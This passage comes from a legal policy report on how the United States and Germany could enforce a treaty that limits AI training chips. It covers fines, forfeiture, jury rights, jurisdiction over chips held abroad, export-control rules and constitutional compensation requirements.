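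The lower fines would have little effect on a large chip owner. A data center with 100,000 chips that each earn $2 an hour takes in $4.8 million a day, so even the adjusted fine for obstruction is only about 1 percent of one day's revenue. A chip statute should tie fines to computing capacity.

| Conduct | What the government should have to prove | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Late form | The owner knew of the duty or had received notice | $100 a day per H100-equivalent |
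| Obstruction | The person knew that officials had a warrant or another right to enter | The same daily fine, and two years in prison |
| False declaration | The person knew that the statement was false | Five years |
| Hiding a cluster | The owner knew the chips were covered and meant to keep them from officials | 10 years and loss of the chips |
| Prohibited use | The person knew what the chips were training and that the law forbade it | 20 years and loss of the chips |

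At $100 per chip per day, a lab that declared 24 H100 chips 90 days late could owe $216,000, about twice what the chips would have earned in that time. The 20-year maximum sentence matches the one in the bill by Sanders and Casar.

### *Bond* and the hobbyist's garage

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows what can happen when a criminal law copies a treaty's definition. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, took an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another chemical online. She went to another woman's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the woman's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The woman usually noticed them and suffered only a burned thumb.

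Both substances fit the Act's definition of a toxic chemical, and Bond had no peaceful purpose. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. All nine justices agreed that her conviction should be overturned. The majority said that a literal reading of the Act would make a parent a criminal for considering poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. It refused to assume that Congress had used a treaty about war and terrorism to take over ordinary assault cases from the states. Three justices thought the text plainly covered Bond and would have held this use of the Act unconstitutional.

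Treaty negotiators write broad definitions so that governments can't find loopholes. If a legislature uses the same definitions for crimes with long prison terms, judges are more likely to interpret them narrowly, and drafters cannot predict how narrowly.

Suppose a hobbyist renders animated films on 51 used RTX 4090 gaming cards in a garage. Each card has about a third of an H100's total processing performance, so the garage holds 17 H100-equivalents. If the treaty's annex counts gaming cards, the garage contains a covered chip cluster.

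The hobbyist would probably still have to declare the cluster despite *Bond*. Bond benefited from the everyday meaning of "chemical weapon", but "covered chip cluster" has no everyday meaning, and 17 is plainly more than 16. Congress also wouldn't be displacing state criminal law, since no state makes it a crime to fail to register graphics cards. The statute should therefore state that it covers individuals and homes, and reserve prison for people who lie, obstruct, hide chips or misuse them. The hobbyist would first get a letter from Commerce and have 30 days to respond. After that, the fine could reach $1,700 a day, which few hobbyists could pay for long. Section 501 already requires the judge to consider a violator's ability to pay, and a chip statute should do the same.

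### Knowingly or willfully

In criminal law, "knowingly" usually means that the defendant knew the relevant facts. "Willfully" usually means that the defendant also knew the conduct was unlawful, as the Supreme Court explained in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a license.

How much a defendant must know about the facts depends partly on how innocent the property looks. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the owner of a rifle that could fire automatically said he had not known that it could. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, because many people own rifles innocently. In *Freed*, it had not required proof that the owner of hand grenades knew they were unregistered, because anyone who has such weapons should expect the law to regulate them.

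Graphics cards are more like rifles, so under a law that used "knowingly", prosecutors would probably have to prove that the hobbyist knew how many cards were in the garage and roughly how powerful they were. "Willfully" would also require proof that the hobbyist knew about the duty to declare them, or at least knew that failing to do so was illegal. A letter from Commerce containing the calculation would be strong evidence of both.

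The 1998 Act uses both "willfully" and "knowingly". Its bans on obstruction and recordkeeping failures cover only willful conduct, but its criminal penalty applies to anyone who "knowingly violates" them. A prosecutor would still have to prove willfulness, the stricter standard. Courts in civil cases often read "willfully" to include recklessness, so it is also unclear what mental state the $5,000 civil fine requires. A chip statute should define the mental state separately for each offense.

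### Fines after *Jarkesy*

Section 501 also has a constitutional weakness. The State Department notifies the alleged violator, who has 15 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The judge works for the executive branch and sits without a jury. The violator can appeal to a federal court of appeals. But if the fine goes unpaid and the government sues to collect it, the court hearing that suit cannot review whether the fine was valid. The government can also deduct the fine from any money it owes the violator.

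In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a similar procedure violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had used its own tribunal to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the type of remedy mattered most to the Court. Civil penalties punish, and courts historically used juries when they imposed punishment. The charge also closely resembled fraud under the common law.

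The government could defend section 501 under the "public rights" exception, which lets agencies decide some disputes without a jury. The exception has historically covered matters of foreign commerce, and in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) the Supreme Court allowed agencies to impose workplace-safety fines without a jury. Filing a treaty form late has no obvious counterpart in the common law, so a fine for it might survive. A fine for a false declaration would probably be harder to defend because it looks much more like the fraud case.

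On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a safer design for fines in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* The Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million over their handling of customers' location data. The Court ruled 8–1 that these orders did not need a jury, because the companies had no duty to pay them. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the whole case to a jury from the beginning. Until it wins, no interest accrues, and the commission may not hold the order against the company.

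Congress could use the same design for chips. Commerce would propose a fine, and the owner could pay it or wait for a trial. The government will owe many of these owners compensation for their chips, and the statute would have to prevent it from deducting an unpaid fine from that money before a jury had ruled. Such a deduction would recreate one of the features that got the SEC's procedure struck down.

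The notice should also state that payment is voluntary. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about juries but dissented because the companies had paid believing they had to, and he would have refunded their money. The trial reopens both legal and factual questions, so any rule that sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit would need to cover the trial.

Collecting fines under this design is slow. The Justice Department has five years to sue under the communications law, and the Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether the department sues. Fines could still deter chip owners, but the government would rarely collect a disputed fine within the treaty's 120 days.

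A court can also take away an owner's profits. In a penny-stock trader's case decided the same day, the Court treated giving up illegal gains as an equitable remedy, measured by the defendant's gain, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026). The government does not have to show that anyone lost money. That would suit a case about a hidden cluster, which may earn its owner a lot without causing any identifiable person a loss. Equitable remedies traditionally do not require a jury, but having a federal judge order the payment would be safer than having an agency do so.

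### Two kinds of forfeiture

Forfeiture transfers the chips to the government, usually without compensation, while a fine leaves them with the owner. Congress can authorize forfeiture in a criminal case or in a civil case against the property itself.

| | Criminal forfeiture | In rem forfeiture |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The person or company | The chips |
| Conviction | Required | Not required |
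| Standard of proof | Guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, then usually a preponderance for the link to the property | A preponderance, meaning more likely than not |
| When a lender can object | After the court orders forfeiture | During the main case |
| Best suited to | An owner whom prosecutors can convict | Chips whose owner is unknown, dead or in hiding |

Section 229B of the federal criminal code, the 1998 Act's criminal forfeiture provision, covers the proceeds of the offense, anything used to commit it, and all other property, including land and buildings, that someone involved in the crime owned or used. If a chip statute copied that wording, a cloud company that hid one cluster could lose every data center it owned. The section's defense for property with a peaceful purpose would suit chips poorly, as would the Act's definition of a weapon. Congress should limit forfeiture to the hidden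 or misused chips, the equipment that supported them, and the profits.

For in rem cases, the Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 sets most of the procedure:

1. Officials normally need a warrant based on probable cause to seize the property.
2. The government must notify known owners within 60 days.
3. An owner who wants the property back files a claim. The deadline must be at least 35 days after the government mails the notice.
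4. The government then has 90 days to file a forfeiture case, obtain an indictment that seeks the property, or give it back.
5. In court, the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. If it says the property was used to commit a crime, it must show a substantial connection.
6. An innocent owner can still keep the property by proving that it did not know about the offense, or that it did all it reasonably could to stop the offense after finding out.

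The three periods add up to 185 days if everyone uses all the time allowed. That doesn't have to endanger the treaty deadline, because the government holds the chips throughout.

The 2000 act does not cover forfeitures under the customs laws or an older law on illegal exports. In a customs case, the government only has to show probable cause, and the owner must then prove that the property should not be forfeited. Congress should specify that the 2000 act governs forfeitures for failing to declare chips. Otherwise, owners will argue about which procedure applies before they argue about the facts.

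Owners will also want a quick hearing. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), Alabama police seized two cars after finding drugs on people who had borrowed them, and the owners waited more than a year to get the cars back. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate, earlier hearing on whether police may keep the property until then. Chips lose value faster than most cars, so Congress might offer an early hearing anyway. If an owner proved that the chips were never part of a covered cluster, officials could return them within weeks.

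*United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) is a larger obstacle. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The government sought forfeiture of the full amount, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this would be "grossly disproportional" to a reporting offense for which the sentencing guidelines allowed a maximum fine of $5,000.

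A lab that lawfully bought 24 H100s and declared them late would have a similar defense. Its chips cost $750,000, and under the fines suggested above it would owe at most $72,000 for being 30 days late. The government could answer that an unreported cluster is more dangerous than unreported cash, and that argument would be strong against someone who had hidden the chips to train a forbidden model. If the lab was honest but late, the government would be safer collecting the chips, paying compensation and seeking the fine separately.

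### When a lender has a claim on hidden chips

Suppose a company borrowed money from a bank to buy 64 H100s and pledged the chips as security. It still owes $1.2 million when the treaty takes effect, and it hides the chips in a warehouse without the bank's knowledge.

The bank has little protection under the Constitution. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the state owed a woman nothing for her share of a car it took because her husband had used it with a prostitute. The bank's protection comes from statutes. In a criminal case, it can petition the court after the forfeiture order and will usually win if its claim on the chips is older than the offense. In an in rem case, the 2000 act treats a lender with a security interest as an owner, so the bank can use the innocent-owner defense.

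The bank could still end up with nothing, because the 2000 act does not let anyone claim innocent ownership of contraband or other property that is illegal to possess. If the chip statute made it illegal to possess undeclared chips, the government could argue that the bank had no defense. The statute should therefore punish the failure to declare, and state that the chips are not contraband as far as innocent lenders are concerned.

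The other problem is how to pay an innocent party who owns only part of the property. One option under the 2000 act is to give the property to the government, which pays that party after selling it. Under the treaty, the government might have to store or destroy the chips, so there would be no sale. Congress should have the compensation fund pay the lender the debt or the chips' value before the treaty, whichever is lower. At the earlier estimate of $980,000 for 64 two-year-old H100s, the bank would still be short $220,000, which it could try to recover from the company.

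Lenders could also help find hidden chips. If Commerce let them look up their collateral, a bank that found a server missing from the register would have to report it to keep its defense.

### The smuggling prosecutions

Export cases give some idea of how these penalties apply to chips. In a Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in property, including Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’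 broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

Forfeiture only works on chips that officials can seize. In a Florida case, the indictment alleges that 400 older A100 chips reached China before law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of which contained 50 H200s. The Department of Justice is seeking forfeiture of those 50 chips.

Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. The export-control charges in the Florida case carry up to 20 years each. In June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips illegally, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). Earlier arrests have not ended the trade. On October 1, agents arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested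 for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

The Super Micro case, which Fortune (2026) describes as a $2.5 billion scheme, most resembles what treaty inspectors might face. Prosecutors say a recording from December 2025 shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, helping move serial-number stickers between servers with a hair dryer the night before a Commerce inspection. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, 21 months after the recording. The treaty allows less than a fifth of that time for finding and consolidating every covered cluster in the country.

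## Chips held abroad and foreign subsidiaries

American agents can seize hidden chips in Ohio, but they need French permission to enter a data center in France. Many American companies keep chips in other countries, and foreign companies keep chips in the United States, so a chip statute has to specify which of these chips it covers.

International law generally lets a country regulate what happens on its territory (territorial jurisdiction) and what its nationals do anywhere (nationality jurisdiction). The two often overlap. If an American owns a cluster in France, both governments can make rules for it, but only France can send officials to collect it.

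| Who holds the chips | Which country has jurisdiction | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| An American citizen, in France | France by territory, the United States by nationality | Give the citizen orders and punish disobedience at home |
| The French branch of an American company | The same, because a branch is part of the company | Give the company orders |
| A French subsidiary of an American company | France, by territory and by incorporation | Regulate the parent, though direct orders to the subsidiary are disputed |
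| A French company, in Virginia | The United States by territory, France by nationality | Inspect, freeze and collect the chips |

A government can demand a lot of its citizens abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in France who had ignored an order to come home and testify at a criminal trial. A foreign subsidiary is harder to reach because it is a separate legal person, so its parent owns shares in it but does not own its servers.

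Foreign owners of property in the United States have constitutional rights too. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned, even though the United States did not recognize the Soviet government. But section 2502 of title 28 lets foreigners sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government. A Chinese company with chips in Virginia might fail that test. Because it could not then seek compensation in that court, it would have a much stronger argument for an injunction. A chip statute should therefore waive section 2502.

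### When an American statute applies abroad

U.S. courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010), investors who had bought shares in Australia sued over alleged fraud in Florida. The U.S. Supreme Court held that American securities law did not cover the purchases, and it rejected the lower courts' decades-old practice of asking what Congress would have wanted.

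The U.S. Supreme Court's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016) turned this presumption into a test with two steps:

1. Does the statute give a clear, affirmative indication that it applies abroad? If so, it applies as far as its terms allow.
2. If not, what is the statute's "focus", and did the conduct relevant to that focus happen in the United States? If it did, the statute can still apply.

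Suppose a chip statute simply orders "every owner" of a covered cluster to deliver it to a monitored facility, and an American company has a cluster in Singapore. The words "every owner" probably do not satisfy the first step. At the second, a judge would probably decide that the statute's focus is the delivery of chips, which would begin in Singapore. The government could answer that the company's executives made their decisions in California.

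To reach chips held abroad, a US law could not rely only on the danger to Americans at home. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) explains that in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), five Supreme Court justices required relevant conduct in the United States, even if the harm Congress cared about happened there.

Congress can avoid this argument by stating that a duty applies abroad, but it must do so for each duty separately. *RJR Nabisco* concerned a racketeering law that incorporates other crimes, some of which expressly cover conduct abroad. The Court held that the criminal ban applied abroad to the same extent as those crimes, but that private lawsuits under the same law required an injury in the United States. If a chip statute banned certain training "anywhere in the world", its declaration duty might therefore still apply only within the United States.

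### Banning conduct and ordering hardware home

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to ban the activities the treaty forbids on its territory and in any other place under its control. Each member must also apply its criminal law to such activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons" who have its nationality. Natural persons are human beings, so the duty to legislate for conduct abroad does not cover companies.

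Section 229(c) of title 18, which is part of the 1998 Act, carries this out. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the ban on chemical weapons applies in four cases:

1. The conduct takes place in the United States.
2. An American national commits it abroad.
3. Someone commits it against an American national abroad.
4. Someone commits it against property that the federal government owns, leases or uses, in any country.

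The Act takes its definition of a national from immigration law, so the second case probably covers only individuals. An American manager of a Singapore subsidiary could face charges, but the subsidiary itself could not on that ground. The Act also counts American ships and aircraft as part of the United States, so it would cover a cluster on an American barge. After a hearing, the President may suspend a violator's right to export American goods, even if the violator is a national living abroad.

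Many countries have been slow to legislate for conduct abroad. The OPCW (2024) counted 153 members that had fully banned chemical weapons at home, but only 131, or 68 percent of all members, that had fully extended their laws abroad. Negotiators of a chip treaty should expect similar gaps.

This model works well for a ban on certain AI training but much less well for an order to ship chips home. An American engineer in a country outside the treaty can obey the ban by not training the model, and hardly any government would order the engineer to train it. To ship chips home, the owner would have to disconnect the servers, break contracts with customers, get an export permit and clear customs, all under local law. A government that opposed the order could block the shipment at any of these steps.

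### Sanctions that cover subsidiaries

American sanctions on Cuba and Iran go further than the 1998 Act by covering foreign companies that Americans own or control. The Iran rules originally covered foreign branches but not subsidiaries, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC IRAN IFSR 31 CFR 561.202*, a commentary for sanctions lawyers. After Congress changed the law in 2012, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added subsidiaries in its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by*, these subsidiaries may not knowingly do business with Iran that would be illegal for an American.

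The government can fine the American parent if its subsidiary breaks this rule, which avoids having to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Subsidiaries had from October 9, 2012, to March 8, 2013, to wind down existing business, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). Those five months are longer than the draft agreement's 120-day period.

Rules like these have caused serious disputes with allies. In the mid-1960s Fruehauf-France, a French company with an American majority owner, agreed to supply 60 truck trailers bound for China. The U.S. Treasury told the parent to have the contract canceled. The French minority directors went to court, and in *Fruehauf v. Massardy* (1965) the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract. The court was worried about the company's survival and more than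 600 jobs. The Treasury dropped its demand because the American parent no longer controlled the company.

A larger dispute followed in 1982, when President Reagan responded to martial law in Poland by barring foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. France ordered Dresser-France, an American-owned company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain told companies to ignore the American rules. The Reagan administration answered with temporary denial orders. A Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary to fulfill its contract, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the subsidiary. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November, about five months after extending them to subsidiaries.

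The European Union wrote this kind of resistance into law in 1996. Its blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with listed American laws, including the subsidiary rules for Cuba and Iran. Companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause, and the European Commission can let a company comply if refusing would seriously harm it. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's top court held that the ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to comply. A company that drops an Iranian customer may have to prove that it did so for some reason other than complying with those laws.

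The EU's blocking statute would cover a chip statute only if the EU added it to the list, which is unlikely if the EU's members had joined the treaty. In each of these disputes, the host government disagreed with the American policy itself. But the American rules mostly barred subsidiaries from trading, and an order to hand over their main equipment to another country would probably meet more resistance.

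### The 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department has recently tried another approach, which depends on who uses the chips. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country.

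BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, largely closes that route. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The rule applies regardless of where the data center is or who owns it.

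The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft agreement's threshold for a covered cluster. For example, a Japanese data center renting 700 H100s to a company in Shenzhen would be below the limit, but if a linked data center rented the same company another 100, the two together would exceed it. The result would be the same if the company rented through its Japanese subsidiary, because the test is based on the ultimate parent.

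The rule also covers later changes of use. If the Japanese data center bought its chips for local customers and then rented 800 of them to the company in Shenzhen, it would need a license even though no chip had moved. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

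The United States claims authority over a Japanese data center because its chips depend on American technology. Avellar and Grunewald quote the government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods", and explain the limits of that authority. The Commerce Department can fine a foreign company on its own, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition, and tracing chips through foreign owners may be impractical without help from their governments. The threat of losing future chips is probably the strongest incentive to obey, but it would weaken under a treaty that restricted new chips for everyone.

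A chip statute could borrow the remote-access rule's idea of controlling how chips are used without moving them, but it would need a different test. The rule's test depends mainly on who the customer is, while the treaty would forbid certain training runs by anyone. A coalition led by the United States and China could hardly keep a test aimed at Chinese customers. The statute could instead forbid Americans to run, pay for or assist prohibited training on chips anywhere.

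### A subsidiary with 5,000 chips

Suppose an American company's subsidiary owns 5,000 H100s, which cost about $156 million at the 2025 price. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run on those chips could reach the draft agreement's main training limit in less than two and a half days.

If the chips are in another treaty state, that state must find and consolidate them by day 120. The draft agreement makes each government responsible for clusters in its "jurisdiction", but a country can also have jurisdiction over its nationals abroad. If the United States read the word that way, it might order the parent company to bring the chips home while the host government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them locally. Both countries might also register the chips, so the treaty body would have 10,000 on record but inspectors would find 5,000. Using "territory" instead of "jurisdiction"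 would avoid both problems.

Two orders could also lead to two claims for compensation. In *Seery v. United States* (1955), the Court of Claims let an American citizen seek compensation for the U.S. Army's use of her property in Austria, so a foreign location does not necessarily defeat a takings claim. The company should receive one payment, from the government that takes the chips.

If the chips are in a country that has not joined the treaty and forbids their export, an American order to ship them would require the parent to make its subsidiary commit a crime. The subsidiary's directors could refuse, and a local court could appoint an administrator to run it, as in *Fruehauf*. Daily fines on the parent would not get the chips shipped.

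American courts already make some allowance for parties that cannot comply with a court order without breaking foreign law. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company had not produced bank records in an American lawsuit because Swiss law made disclosure a crime. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the company's case, since it had tried in good faith to comply. The Court suggested that the result might be different for a company that had deliberately arranged for foreign law to block disclosure. A chip statute needs the same limit, or owners could move their servers to a country with an export ban and then use the ban as an excuse for not complying.

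### Location or ownership

A treaty could make each country responsible for the chips on its territory or for the chips that its nationals own.

| Rule | Chips in a treaty state | Chips in a non-party that forbids export |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | The host collects them | No treaty government collects them, and the parent has no duties |
| Ownership only | The host may still demand them, so the owner faces two orders | The parent must deliver what local law keeps in place |
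| Location first, ownership as a backup | The host collects them, and the parent only reports them | The parent reports them, may not sell them and must prevent forbidden training |

Location is a better main rule than ownership for deciding which country is responsible for a chip, because a server is in only one country at a time and that country's officials can visit it. Ownership is often shared or hidden. If American and Japanese companies each owned half of a joint venture, both governments could claim its chips, or each could leave them to the other. An ownership rule would also make China responsible for a Chinese company's servers in Virginia.

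Location alone, however, would reward companies for moving chips to non-parties before the treaty begins. A combined rule could read:

> (a) This Act applies to every covered chip in the United States, whoever owns it.
>
> (b) If a covered chip is in another treaty state, that state's law governs its collection. An American owner or parent must report the chip to Commerce but need not deliver it to the United States.
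>
> (c) If a covered chip is in a state outside the treaty, an American owner or parent must report it. The owner or parent may not sell the chip or use it for training that the treaty forbids, and must prevent any company it controls from doing either. Within 30 days it must apply for local permission to move the chip to a treaty state, and it must move the chip within 60 days after receiving permission.
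>
> (d) An owner or parent does not violate paragraph (c) if local law leaves it no lawful way to comply, provided that it promptly told Commerce, tried in good faith to get permission and did not cause the conflict. This paragraph does not excuse an individual who knowingly takes part in forbidden training.
>
> (e) A treaty state's receipt for a chip ends every duty under this Act to surrender it. No one may receive compensation twice for the same chip.
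>
> (f) Paragraphs (b) to (e) apply outside the United States.

Paragraph (f) addresses the first step of *RJR Nabisco*. The statute could follow the Iran rules and define a company's parent as an entity that holds at least half of its shares, holds a majority of its board seats or otherwise controls it. It should treat the sale of a subsidiary as a sale of the subsidiary's chips, because a parent could otherwise sell the subsidiary to a local buyer and leave the servers running.

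The 5,000 chips in the non-party country might still stay there for years. The treaty should therefore state that the United States meets its obligations for such chips by enforcing these rules. Otherwise, another country's export ban could put the United States in breach on day 121.

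## How German, British and European human rights law change the draft

If every treaty member collects the chips on its own territory, each one needs a statute that fits its constitution. A compensation clause that would protect the program in the United States could make the statute invalid in Germany. A British court could not strike the statute down. This comparison assumes that Germany and the United Kingdom have joined the treaty and that each orders a company to hand over 24 H100s.

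### Germany requires the price in the statute

Article 14 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects property. Its third paragraph allows expropriation only for the public good, and only by or under a statute that itself determines the type and extent of compensation. Compensation must balance the public interest against the owner's. Owners can take disputes over the amount to the civil courts.

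The Federal Constitutional Court, the only court that can strike down a federal statute, applies this rule strictly. In *BVerfGE 24, 367* (1968), it upheld a Hamburg law that turned dykes into public property after the flood of 1962, but said that a defective compensation clause makes the whole expropriation statute unconstitutional. A severability clause would therefore be much less useful in Germany than in the United States.

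The ruling also allows a legislature to set a fixed price per unit, so a published price list for each chip model could satisfy Article 14. The price may be below market value if that strikes a fair balance. The owner of 64 two-year-old H100s might therefore get less than the $980,000 the chips were worth before the treaty, although a court would expect good reasons for the reduction.

Hamburg's statute transferred title directly, without a separate order to each owner. The court accepts this only in narrow circumstances, because an owner who receives no order has nothing to challenge in the administrative courts. Hamburg could justify it because separate proceedings for each plot would have delayed flood protection. A 120-day treaty deadline would give Germany a similar argument, but individual orders would be safer there. In the United States, they would give owners more to litigate.

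The statute must also specify why the state needs the property. In its *judgment of the First Senate of 17 December 2013* (2013), which concerned an open-pit lignite mine, the court held that a law cannot simply authorize expropriation for "a project serving the common good". Parliament must define the purpose and conditions, and the property must be indispensable to the project. A German chip statute would have to explain why monitoring a small lab's chips in place would not be enough. If the treaty body later lowered the size threshold, Parliament would probably have to approve the change before officials could expropriate the newly covered chips.

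### Why an owner cannot wait and claim money

The American plan depends on owners giving up their chips and suing for the price afterward under the Tucker Act. German law does not allow such a suit if the statute contains no compensation rule.

In the leading case, the owner of a gravel pit near Münster needed a permit to keep using groundwater while digging, as Quimbee's *Groundwater Case* explains. The authorities refused because the pit was close to the city's drinking-water wells. The owner sued for compensation in the civil courts rather than asking an administrative court to overturn the refusal. He argued that the state had in effect expropriated him.

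The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this approach in 1981. An owner who considers a measure an expropriation can claim compensation only if a statute provides for it. If none does, the owner must ask the administrative courts to annul the measure, and those courts must check whether the law behind it contains a proper compensation rule. This rule protects Parliament's control of the budget, because a civil court that awarded compensation without a statute would be spending public money that Parliament had not approved. The gravel owner also lost on the definition of property, because the law had separated the use of groundwater from ownership of the land above it.

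If the German statute had no compensation clause, the company with 24 H100s would have reason to sue at once, because it could lose both the chips and the compensation if it missed the deadline for a challenge. Germany would therefore need the clause to prevent lawsuits, although Congress could safely leave it out.

German judges have developed a limited fallback, which the parliament's research service describes in *Grundsätze der Staatshaftung* (2022). The civil courts can award an owner compensation for an unlawful interference with property, on a principle that goes back to the Prussian legal code of 1794. They generally award the market value of what the owner lost, without future profits. But an owner who had good reason to doubt the measure and failed to challenge it usually cannot recover losses that a challenge would have prevented. The claim does not cover harm from unconstitutional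 statutes or from official acts based on them. It might therefore help a company with only 10 H100s if an official misread a valid statute and took them, but not if the statute was unconstitutional because it lacked a price rule.

### Why a vague promise fails

A drafter might try to solve the problem with one sentence promising compensation whenever the constitution requires it. Rhineland-Palatinate's monument protection law had such a sentence. The state refused to let an industrial firm demolish a 19th-century villa on the firm's land, according to Quimbee's *Monument Protection Act Case*. The firm could find no use for the building, and maintaining it made no economic sense. The law did not let officials consider either fact, as the University of Bonn's *Beispielsfall 1* explains.

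In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the demolition rule was unconstitutional and that the catch-all compensation clause could not save it. The rule was a limit on the use of property, not an expropriation, but it could impose an unreasonable burden in extreme cases. The court set three requirements for a law of this kind:

1. The legislature must first try to avoid hardship through exceptions and transitional periods. It may not impose any burden it likes and then pay for it.
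2. If money is still necessary, the statute must specify who qualifies and how much they get.
3. Officials must decide whether an owner is entitled to compensation when they issue the order. The owner can then judge whether to accept the order or challenge it.

The state had until June 2001 to pass a new law, according to a paper from the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz (2000), the state parliament.

The compensation clause proposed earlier for Congress, which preserves an owner's right to sue for just compensation, would fail this test on its own because it leaves the claims court to work out the price. A German statute would need to set out the price list, the valuation date and the treatment of lost rental income.

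A chip order can leave the amount of compensation to be decided later. When Thuringia approved a motorway across a quarry in 2003, the Federal Administrative Court told the state that part of the decision was too imprecise, according to the legal database Lexploria. The state then added that affected landowners were entitled to compensation, and left its amount and scale to separate expropriation proceedings. The quarry company later complained to the European Court of Human Rights. A chip order should therefore go further and list the losses that the government will pay for, such as the hardware and the cost of disconnecting it.

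### Is shredding a chip an expropriation?

To apply any of these rules, officials must be able to tell an expropriation from a mere limit on property. The court held in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) that an expropriation must transfer property to the state or to someone else who benefits. Under that test, destroying a chip is not an expropriation, because no one receives the chip.

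The case concerned nuclear power. A 2002 law had given each German reactor a fixed amount of electricity that it could still produce before closing. In late 2010 a new government extended this by law, adding about 12 years' worth of production per reactor. The Fukushima disaster in Japan happened three months after the extension took effect. In 2011 Parliament canceled the extra amounts and set fixed closing dates, and energy companies sued.

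The court found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors or the right to produce the electricity. It also accepted most of the law as a limit on property. Canceling the 2010 allowances required no compensation, since the companies had done little to earn them and had held them for only a few months. But two kinds of loss did require a remedy:

- Vattenfall and RWE could not use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, while their competitors E.ON and EnBW could. Vattenfall stood to lose about 30 percent of its original allowance and RWE 5 or 6 percent.
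- Some companies might have invested in their reactors between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011, relying on the extension. They deserved something for investments that the 2011 law had made worthless.

The judgment suggests how a German court might classify different chip orders.

| What happens to the chips | Probable classification | What the statute needs |
|---|---|---|
| They move to a monitored facility, and the owner keeps title | Limit on property | Exceptions, time to adjust, and payment in cases of hardship |
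| The state takes title and runs them | Expropriation | A full compensation rule under Article 14(3) |
| The owner must have them shredded | Limit on property, but an unusually severe one | Probably compensation for owners who broke no law |
| The state takes title only to shred them | Uncertain | A full compensation rule, to be safe |

The last row is uncertain because the state would take title to the chips but have no use for them. The court explained that governments often take property because it is harmful, as when they confiscate the proceeds of crime, and that this is generally not expropriation. In 1966 it had ruled that killing dogs suspected of rabies was not expropriation either.

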